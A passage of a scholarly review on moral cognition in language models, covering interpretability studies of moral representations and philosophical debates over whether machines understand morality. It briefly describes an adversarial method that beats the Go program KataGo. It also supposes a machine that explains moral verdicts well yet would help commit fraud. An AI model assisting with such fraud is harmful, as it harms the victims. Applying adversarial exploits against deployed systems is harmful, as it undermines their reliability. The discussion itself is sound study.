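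Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but overlapped. Six directions for non-moral concepts averaged only 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the moral directions share a component specific to morality, but notes that the similarity could instead reflect the emotional charge of moral sentences.

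Another weakness of the comparison is that the non-moral concepts, which included verb tense, grammatical number, topic and sentiment, have little to do with one another, whereas the six foundations all belong to one subject. Six kinds of illness or six kinds of sport would be a fairer control. The vocabulary of the sentences may also explain much of the probes' success. At the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words, each probe for the main model already classified at least 15 of 16 test sentences correctly.

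Reblitz-Richardson then studied dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would prolong his agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. On average, the directions for the two foundations in a dilemma explained about 12% of the dilemma's direction, 2.7 times as much as the directions for two unrelated foundations.

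The overlap is real but small. The paper interprets the large remainder as a representation of the conflict itself, but also suggests that style explains part of it, since the dilemmas are brief stories and the other examples are plain statements. Testing the probes on brief stories that contain a wrong but no conflict would help separate these explanations.

Reblitz-Richardson also grouped the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states for moral sentences without using the foundation labels. The groups barely matched the six foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So a probe trained on labelled examples can find each foundation, but the hidden states are not mainly organized by foundation. This also counts against Yu and colleagues' conclusion about independent parts of morality. Reblitz-Richardson lists the small dataset and the single family of models as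 limitations, and describes the study's few interventions as preliminary because they lacked controls.

### Whether a model has separate moral machinery

A component that affects moral verdicts might affect every other kind of verdict just as much. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They started with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. In each model, they had identified ten heads that strongly affected moral answers. These heads might respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind, or just to the word "morally" in the question.

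To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words.

| Kind of pair | Shared wording | Better version | Worse version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
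| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

Other pairs concerned how well someone made or did something. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed. On a scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs received an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2. The researchers gave each model every phrase followed by "is morally" and, separately, by "is" alone, and measured how strongly it favoured words such as "good" over words such as "wrong" as the next word. Before running any model on the new pairs, they wrote down their hypotheses and how they would interpret each outcome.

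For each head, they ran the worse version of a phrase with that head's output copied from the better version, and measured how far the answer moved. They then divided this by the sum of the movements for all the heads to get that head's share. If copying one head's output moved the answer by 0.02 and the sum was 0.20, that head's share would be 10%.

With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads had the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, a ratio of 1.00. Without it, the ratio was 0.90. Removing the ten heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better version by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the others when "morally" was present, and by 18% and 21% when it was not. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, such as smothering a crying baby, removing the heads reduced the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable acts by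 37% to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

The heads are not even specific to norms. When the prompt did not include "morally", they had the same share for phrases such as "winning the raffle" and "losing the raffle", which describe good or bad luck rather than conduct. Liga and colleagues therefore describe the heads as part of a general system for evaluation.

The results depended heavily on the choice of control. In an earlier comparison with neutral pairs, about matters such as the weather, 442 of the 512 heads in one model had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. When the researchers instead used pairs about other norms with the same wording around them, the average effect was almost the same for both kinds. With only the neutral controls, they could easily have concluded that most of the model was devoted to morality.

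Liga and colleagues also examined components they had selected for responding more to moral prompts than to neutral ones. Most turned out to respond to the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as a moral phrase did.

The models represent the difference between morality and other norms. When they had to complete "is a matter of", their completions matched the kind of norm the raters had chosen for 81% to 92% of the phrases, compared with 20% by chance. A probe can read this information, but the information has little effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing or exchanging the direction that carries it weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all.

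Removing the ten heads leaves most of the preference intact, so other components contribute, and the researchers do not know exactly what each head computes. Removing the heads had a clear effect in only about half of the models when they had to choose between two options instead of supplying an evaluative word. The phrases were short and in English, and the models completed sentences without holding a conversation or reasoning first. Much larger models that reason before answering might be organised differently.

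The heads might also be used only after the model has judged the act, to pass on the results of several separate processes. Liga and colleagues looked at what feeds into the heads and found almost no difference between moral and other pairs. This makes a separate moral process earlier in the model less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What this implies about people

The finding is relevant to a long dispute over whether people treat morality as a separate domain, as Elliot Turiel held, or judge it with a general ability to evaluate conduct. Liga and colleagues take no side because they studied only language models. But their result strengthens Fu's argument that a learner can make moral judgments without a faculty devoted to morality, at least when the judgments are as simple as condemning someone who mocks a crying child.

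Such judgments require much less than the ones Mikhail's theory is meant to explain, because a model can almost get the answer from the words "comforting" and "mocking" alone. None of these studies tests whether a model represents the means of an act separately from its side effects. To test this, researchers could write stories like those about Ned and Oscar, train a probe to detect whether the harm is a means, and then alter that information inside the model. If the verdict changed accordingly, the model would be using something like a structural description.

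*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests models for the bias that Joshua Knobe found in people's judgments of intention. Human participants gave harmful side effects an average intentionality rating of 7.62 and beneficial ones 4.47. Versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma that had only learned to predict text showed no strong difference, but further training increased it in all of them. That training therefore changed how the models attribute intentions, and Mikhail's theory treats such attributions as an input to the moral verdict.

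A model's settings start out essentially random, so any separate moral machinery inside it would come from training. Finding such machinery would show that a system devoted to morality can be learned, so evidence of a distinct moral system in people would not be enough to prove it innate. People learn under quite different conditions from models, so they could still have a distinct system even if researchers continued to find only shared machinery in models.

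## Arguments over whether a machine could understand morality

Researchers could trace every step by which a language model reached a moral verdict and still disagree about whether the model understood the verdict. Some philosophers hold that no program could understand morality, whatever it computes. Others hold that a machine with the right abilities would understand it, though several of them deny that any existing system has those abilities.

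### Manipulating symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters in the rulebook, copies out the ones it prescribes in reply, and passes them back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. If the questions were about lost wallets, he could give excellent moral advice without understanding either the questions or his answers.

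1. A computer program manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding requires a grasp of what symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce that grasp.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough to understand anything, including morality.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and we should no more expect him to understand Chinese than we expect a single neuron to understand English. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics responded that his head would then contain two systems, and that the one answering in English knows nothing about the other. The reply shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the whole system understands it, but gives no positive reason to think that it does.

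Searle's argument is also a problem for defenders of moral grammar. In Mikhail's model, the mind turns a story into an act tree and the tree into a verdict, and a computer could carry out each step by following formal rules. If following formal rules is never enough for understanding, then people's moral understanding must come from something about them other than a moral grammar.

Fu discusses a related objection that language models cannot understand language in a deep way because they have no intention to communicate. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore respond to such doubts with a general theory of meaning that extends beyond humans, and use it to describe language models as "meaning-agents". Whether a model's words mean anything therefore depends partly on which theory of meaning is right.

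Fluent text is poor evidence for or against a machine's understanding of morality. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent writing, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that this tendency does not prove that every such impression is mistaken.

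### Feeling nothing

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. The philosopher Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks that algorithms resemble zombies in some of what they do, and that neither could be a moral agent. Much of her case rests on this argument:

1. A moral agent must understand what it means to hurt someone.
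2. Nobody can understand this without knowing from experience what pain is like.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

Véliz imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. She does not require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has some idea of what pain is like.

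The philosopher Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a being that has never felt pain can still grasp much of the concept. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. This knowledge would be enough for the being to work out its obligations. Humans also understand much that they have not experienced. We understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

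Semler then describes a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers the victim compensation. Semler sees no reason to excuse the zombie from responsibility just because it does not know what being harmed feels like. But no such being exists, and Semler admits the argument that one could exist is partly speculative.

Véliz's argument seems strongest for wrongs that consist in suffering. Explaining why cruelty is wrong soon involves saying that it hurts, and people who have been hurt already know why that matters. A machine without feelings might have to take this on trust, as Eleanor trusted Mary about farms, and on Hills's view it could then know that pain matters without understanding why. But many wrongs involve no suffering. Taking a few pounds from a rich man's account hurts nobody if he never notices, yet a machine could grasp why it is wrong from facts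 about ownership and consent.

Véliz argues that programmed instructions only approximate moral reasons, in reply to the possible objection that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. A machine programmed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. A programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the next unforeseen case would cause the same problem. This argument is stronger against handwritten rules than against language models, which learn without a list of exceptions. But a model trained on human approval also learns an approximation, since people sometimes approve of bad answers.

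Véliz's more important worry is that treating algorithms as moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about assigning responsibility, but it is irrelevant to whether a machine understands morality. Employers can be responsible for what their staff do at work even when the staff understand morality.

### Acting for reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to autonomous weapons. According to Semler, they argue that morality is not codifiable, so nobody could program a robot to deliberate morally. Their other objection concerns the reasons behind an action. Its general form applies to any machine:

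1. To act for a reason, an agent needs mental states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Machines do not have these states.
3. Even a machine that always did the right thing would therefore never do it for the right reasons.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. A person might offer because the shopper's arms ache. Véliz says the shopper's struggle is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason.

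In reply to the point about codes, Semler says that a machine need not work from a moral rulebook. Delphi, for example, learned from verdicts without a list of principles. On mental states, Semler argues that many beliefs and desires have no particular feel. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Similarly, someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. On a widely held view, a state is a desire because it combines with beliefs to produce action. A machine with such a state would therefore have a desire, and if its desire to do what is right led it to help a stranger, it would be acting for a moral reason.

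This reply succeeds against the claim that no machine could ever act for a reason, but it does not show that any existing machine does. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that existing language models lack mental states on two leading approaches. One attributes beliefs to a system based on patterns in its behaviour, and the other requires suitable internal representations. But Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, whose work is cited in *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), think AI systems may satisfy key conditions of prominent theories of representation and of dispositions to act.

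### Moral indifference

In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the *New York Times* about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They argued that moral thinking means constraining one's own thought by principles about what ought to be, and that ChatGPT was morally indifferent because it had no such principles, only restrictions its developers had imposed. As evidence they printed an exchange about whether it would be ethical to make Mars habitable for humans, in which ChatGPT took no position and replied that it had no moral beliefs.

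That reply is weak evidence because it reflects how OpenAI trained the product. Developers can also train a model to take firm positions, and many newer models refuse requests on moral grounds. A model's denial that it has moral beliefs is no more reliable than another model's claim to have them.

The essay's point about imposed restrictions is harder to answer. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, the philosopher Lu (2026) similarly distinguishes ethics that designers impose on a machine from "AI's own ethics". But people do not choose where their morality comes from either. If moral grammarians are right, people inherit part of it and learn the rest from those who raise them. A principle can therefore be someone's own even if it came from outside them.

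Lu avoids this problem by asking what a system can do with its principles. To have its own ethics, a system must be able to work out which principles to adopt, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. Lu holds that current language models cannot work out which principles to adopt because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next word. That conclusion does not follow, because predicting the next word of a good argument may require working out the argument. The requirement that a system revise its principles is harder for these models to meet. A model may notice during a conversation that two of its principles conflict and revise them, but its parameters usually stay the same, so it starts the next conversation with the old principles.

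### Understanding as a set of abilities

Hills's account of moral understanding, which she developed for people, provides the simplest argument in favour of machines. Semler uses it as follows:

1. To understand why an act is wrong is to be able to follow, give and apply explanations of why it is wrong, in this case and in similar ones.
2. None of these abilities requires consciousness.
3. An entity that had them all would therefore understand, even if it were not conscious.

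Storing the right answers would not give a machine the abilities involved in understanding morality, because those abilities extend to cases nobody has thought of yet, while a stored answer is useful only for the question it fits. Semler suggests a related test for possessing concepts. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Similarly, a machine with the concept of betrayal should be able to recognise that a patient can betray a doctor as well as the reverse.

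Even by this standard, recognising moral reasons is not enough. Semler imagines someone who identifies the relevant considerations, gives each the weight that a rulebook assigns, and acts accordingly, but has no idea why the weights are what they are. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a different gap in language models, some of which did very well at agreeing or disagreeing with single moral statements but often struggled to choose between two.

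Searle would reject the argument's starting point, because he thinks a system could have every outward ability and no understanding. This position is consistent, but abilities are also our main evidence that other people understand. Anyone who accepts them as proof of understanding in a colleague but not in a machine needs to identify a relevant difference. Véliz proposes that the difference is the capacity to feel.

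Recent work suggests that the question may not have a yes-or-no answer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention a 2026 paper by Beckmann and Queloz, who use research on the internal workings of models to argue that understanding comes in tiers. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, offer a framework for asking more precise questions about what AI systems understand. For morality, researchers might ask separately whether a model understands theft and whether it understands humiliation.

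### What Go players concluded about AlphaGo

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Lu, few observers credited it with insight, because it won by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with formulas people had written. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, learned first from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. They found strategies that professionals then studied and adopted, and people began to say that AlphaGo understood Go more deeply than any human.

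Lu argues that we should treat moral systems as we treat game-playing systems, which we credit with insight when externally supplied rules no longer explain their play. If a machine handled new moral cases in original ways, developed principles that nobody had given it, and taught people something, the best explanation might be that it had a morality of its own. Lu is explaining when that description is warranted, not claiming to prove that the machine would be a full moral agent.

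Morality has no equivalent of winning a game of Go, which weakens the analogy. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a surprising move that keeps winning must be good, but there is no comparable test of whether a surprising moral principle is a discovery or a blunder. The principle's influence on human experts doesn't settle the question either, since people can also learn bad ideas from a persuasive source.

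People may have been too quick to assume that programs understand even Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported a way to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then fails to defend. Amateurs can learn the method. This weakness went unnoticed through years of excellent play, and a long record of good moral advice could hide a similar one.

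### A sense of justice without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from John Rawls's later political philosophy. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls counts someone as a person, for political purposes, if she has two "moral powers", the capacity to form and pursue a conception of what is good in life and the capacity for a sense of justice. A sense of justice consists of understanding the principles of justice, applying them, and being moved to act *from* them, not merely in accordance with them.

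Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the first two parts are purely cognitive. Rawls expects schools to teach children enough to understand the principles, so understanding them cannot require a philosopher's grasp. Applying them means judging, for instance, whether a proposed law would violate some group's basic liberties. Neither task obviously requires feeling, so Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no obstacle to a machine doing both. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether such a machine would understand morality, because a pupil could know the principles and the standard reasons for them, apply them competently, and still lack some of the abilities on Hills's list.

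It is less clear that a machine could act from the principles. Rawls wants to exclude citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think his concern is reliability. On their reading, someone acts from justice if she would keep to it even when breaking it would benefit her, and a machine could be reliable in this way without feeling anything. They suggest putting the machine in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, to see whether it treats both situations alike. Researchers could also look inside the machine for evidence that the principles influence its choices. Nobody can test people this thoroughly, and Kant thought we can never be certain even of our own motives.

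Reliability alone does not seem to be enough, however. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that internal software could help by blocking any unjust action a system proposed. A prisoner whose guards stop her from stealing is reliably honest in the same sense, but she is not acting from honesty. Their case therefore depends on evidence from inside the machine, because only that could show whether the principle shapes what the machine proposes or just blocks some of its proposals.

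They do not think current systems have either moral power, and they expect future systems to have them only if developers set out to build them in. One obstacle is that Rawls attributes the powers to someone who exercises them over a complete life, while a running copy of a language model may last only a few minutes.

### What the accounts imply about one good answer

Suppose a user tells a language model that her bank has mistakenly paid a stranger's wages into her account, and asks whether she may spend the money. The model replies that she may not, because the bank's mistake gave her no right to the money, which still belongs to the person who earned it. The verdict is correct and the reason is good. Whether the model understands why she should not spend the money depends on what understanding is.

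| Account | Does the model understand? | The fact that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hills: six abilities | Yes, if it has all six | Whether it does as well on related cases, and whether its stated reasons determine its verdicts |
| Sliwa: enough moral knowledge | Yes, if it can know things | Whether it has beliefs, and access to them that guides what it does |
| Howard: a fitting feeling as well as a reason | No, unless it can have such a feeling | Whether it has emotions |
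| Véliz: experience of pleasure and pain | No | Whether it is sentient |
| Searle: a grasp of meaning that no program can supply | No, if it is only running a program | Whether anything besides the program gives its words meaning |

On Hills's account, one answer is far too little evidence of understanding. The model has given an explanation and drawn a conclusion from the facts. A tester would still have to give it verdicts and ask for the reasons, both in this case and in similar ones, such as an inheritance sent to the wrong cousin. She would also have to check whether the model would change its verdict if the reason no longer applied, for instance if the money were a refund that the bank owed the user. Reversing the order of considerations often changes models' verdicts on hard dilemmas, but those results are weak evidence about a case as easy as this one.

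Sliwa's account credits Julie with moral understanding but could deny it to an articulate machine. Sliwa and Riaz both treat moral understanding as knowledge, which requires belief. If the machine has no beliefs, its explanation doesn't express understanding any more than a good textbook paragraph does.

Howard's answer depends on what an emotion is. The Stoics thought that having an emotion meant agreeing to certain value judgments, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that this account allows for emotions that nobody feels. They also cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues arguing that language models may have "functional emotions", internal representations of emotion concepts that influence what the models do. A sentimentalist who accepted these as emotions could say that the model understands. But most people who think that understanding requires concern for the unpaid stranger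 probably mean that the concern must be felt.

Arpaly and Markovits ask instead whether the model deserves credit for its answer. That depends on whether it responded to the stranger's claim to the money or only produced the kind of answer that raters had rewarded.

Researchers can investigate some of these facts now by testing the model on related cases and altering its internal states to see which reasons affect its verdicts. But there is no agreed test for sentience, and no experiment on the model's behaviour could satisfy Searle. People who disagree about whether the model understands may therefore agree on every result anyone can collect.

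### Whether the source of the rules matters

Semler's thesis begins with TJ, an extraterrestrial who lands on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people. Semler asks whether our judgment of TJ as a moral agent or not should change if we learned that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms, or that a magician had conjured TJ into existence. We can ask the same about a machine that learned the rules of human moral grammar from text, rather than developing them from an innate starting state as people did.

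None of the accounts in the table makes understanding depend on where the rules came from. A machine with the same rules as people would have the same moral competence in Mikhail's sense. It might also share their lack of understanding, since most people who applied a distinction between means and side effects could not explain it. Building the rules in from the start would not help it understand either. The theorem prover that applies double effect had its rules before it processed any cases, and it is among the least plausible candidates for moral understanding.

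Some philosophers think that what a mental state represents depends partly on what evolution or learning shaped it to track. A sceptic could say that training shaped a language model to predict text and please raters, not to track right and wrong. But natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, so the same objection could be raised against people's innate moral rules.

Innateness would still matter as evidence. If all humans start with the same moral grammar, then two people who agree about a few cases probably share rules that will make them agree about many others. A machine that reached the same verdicts in a different way might disagree with people once the cases became unfamiliar. Researchers would therefore need to test a machine on more cases, and stranger ones, than they would a person before concluding that it had the same rules.

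Fu reaches a similar conclusion about where moral abilities come from. Fu thinks that GPT-4 shows some moral cognition because it can identify norms, draw moral inferences and make new moral statements, although it does these things quite differently from people. Fu argues that GPT-4 is not responsible in the way an adult is, mainly because it lacks individual agency, and also because it lacks emotions and empathy.

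### Rules without concern

One can imagine a machine that has all the right moral rules and explains every verdict well, but does not care about right and wrong. It would give an excellent answer if someone asked whether it is wrong to cheat pensioners out of their savings, but it would still help with the fraud if asked.

Fu uses a psychological framework from Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which one mechanism picks up norms from the surroundings and another stores them, recognises when they apply, and motivates people to obey and enforce them. The machine has all of these capacities except the motivation to obey and enforce norms.

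Hills's account could grant the machine understanding, but Howard's would not, and the same is true for psychopathic offenders. The machine also lacks a sense of justice as Rawls defines it. Véliz agrees with David Hume that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally, and concludes that a being without feelings could not appreciate moral reasons. She adds that greater intelligence would not make such a being care, because almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

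Semler agrees that moral agents need motivation but denies that motivation must involve feeling. A machine could want others to be well off, in the sense that this goal directs its actions. It might even have fewer selfish desires than people do, since satisfying them would give it no pleasure. Semler points out that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. That does not quite answer Véliz, because someone who helps a stranger purely for the stranger's sake may still be moved by sympathy, which is a feeling.

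The philosopher R. M. Hare observed in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas", to report what others condemn without condemning it themselves. If judging an act wrong always involves some motivation to avoid it, then a machine that doesn't care about avoiding fraud never judges it wrong and only reports that people call it wrong. This requirement seems too strict, because a severely depressed person can lose all motivation and keep her moral knowledge. But she learned what "wrong" means when she still cared. A machine that had never cared might be more like an anthropologist who can predict and explain every verdict under a foreign system of taboos without believing any of them.

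An anthropologist can understand why people condemn an act without understanding why it is wrong. The two kinds of understanding would usually produce the same answers, but they should differ when nearly everyone is mistaken, as whole societies have been about slavery. A machine that knew only what people condemn could point out inconsistencies in their judgments, but it would have no grounds for concluding that those judgments were wrong.
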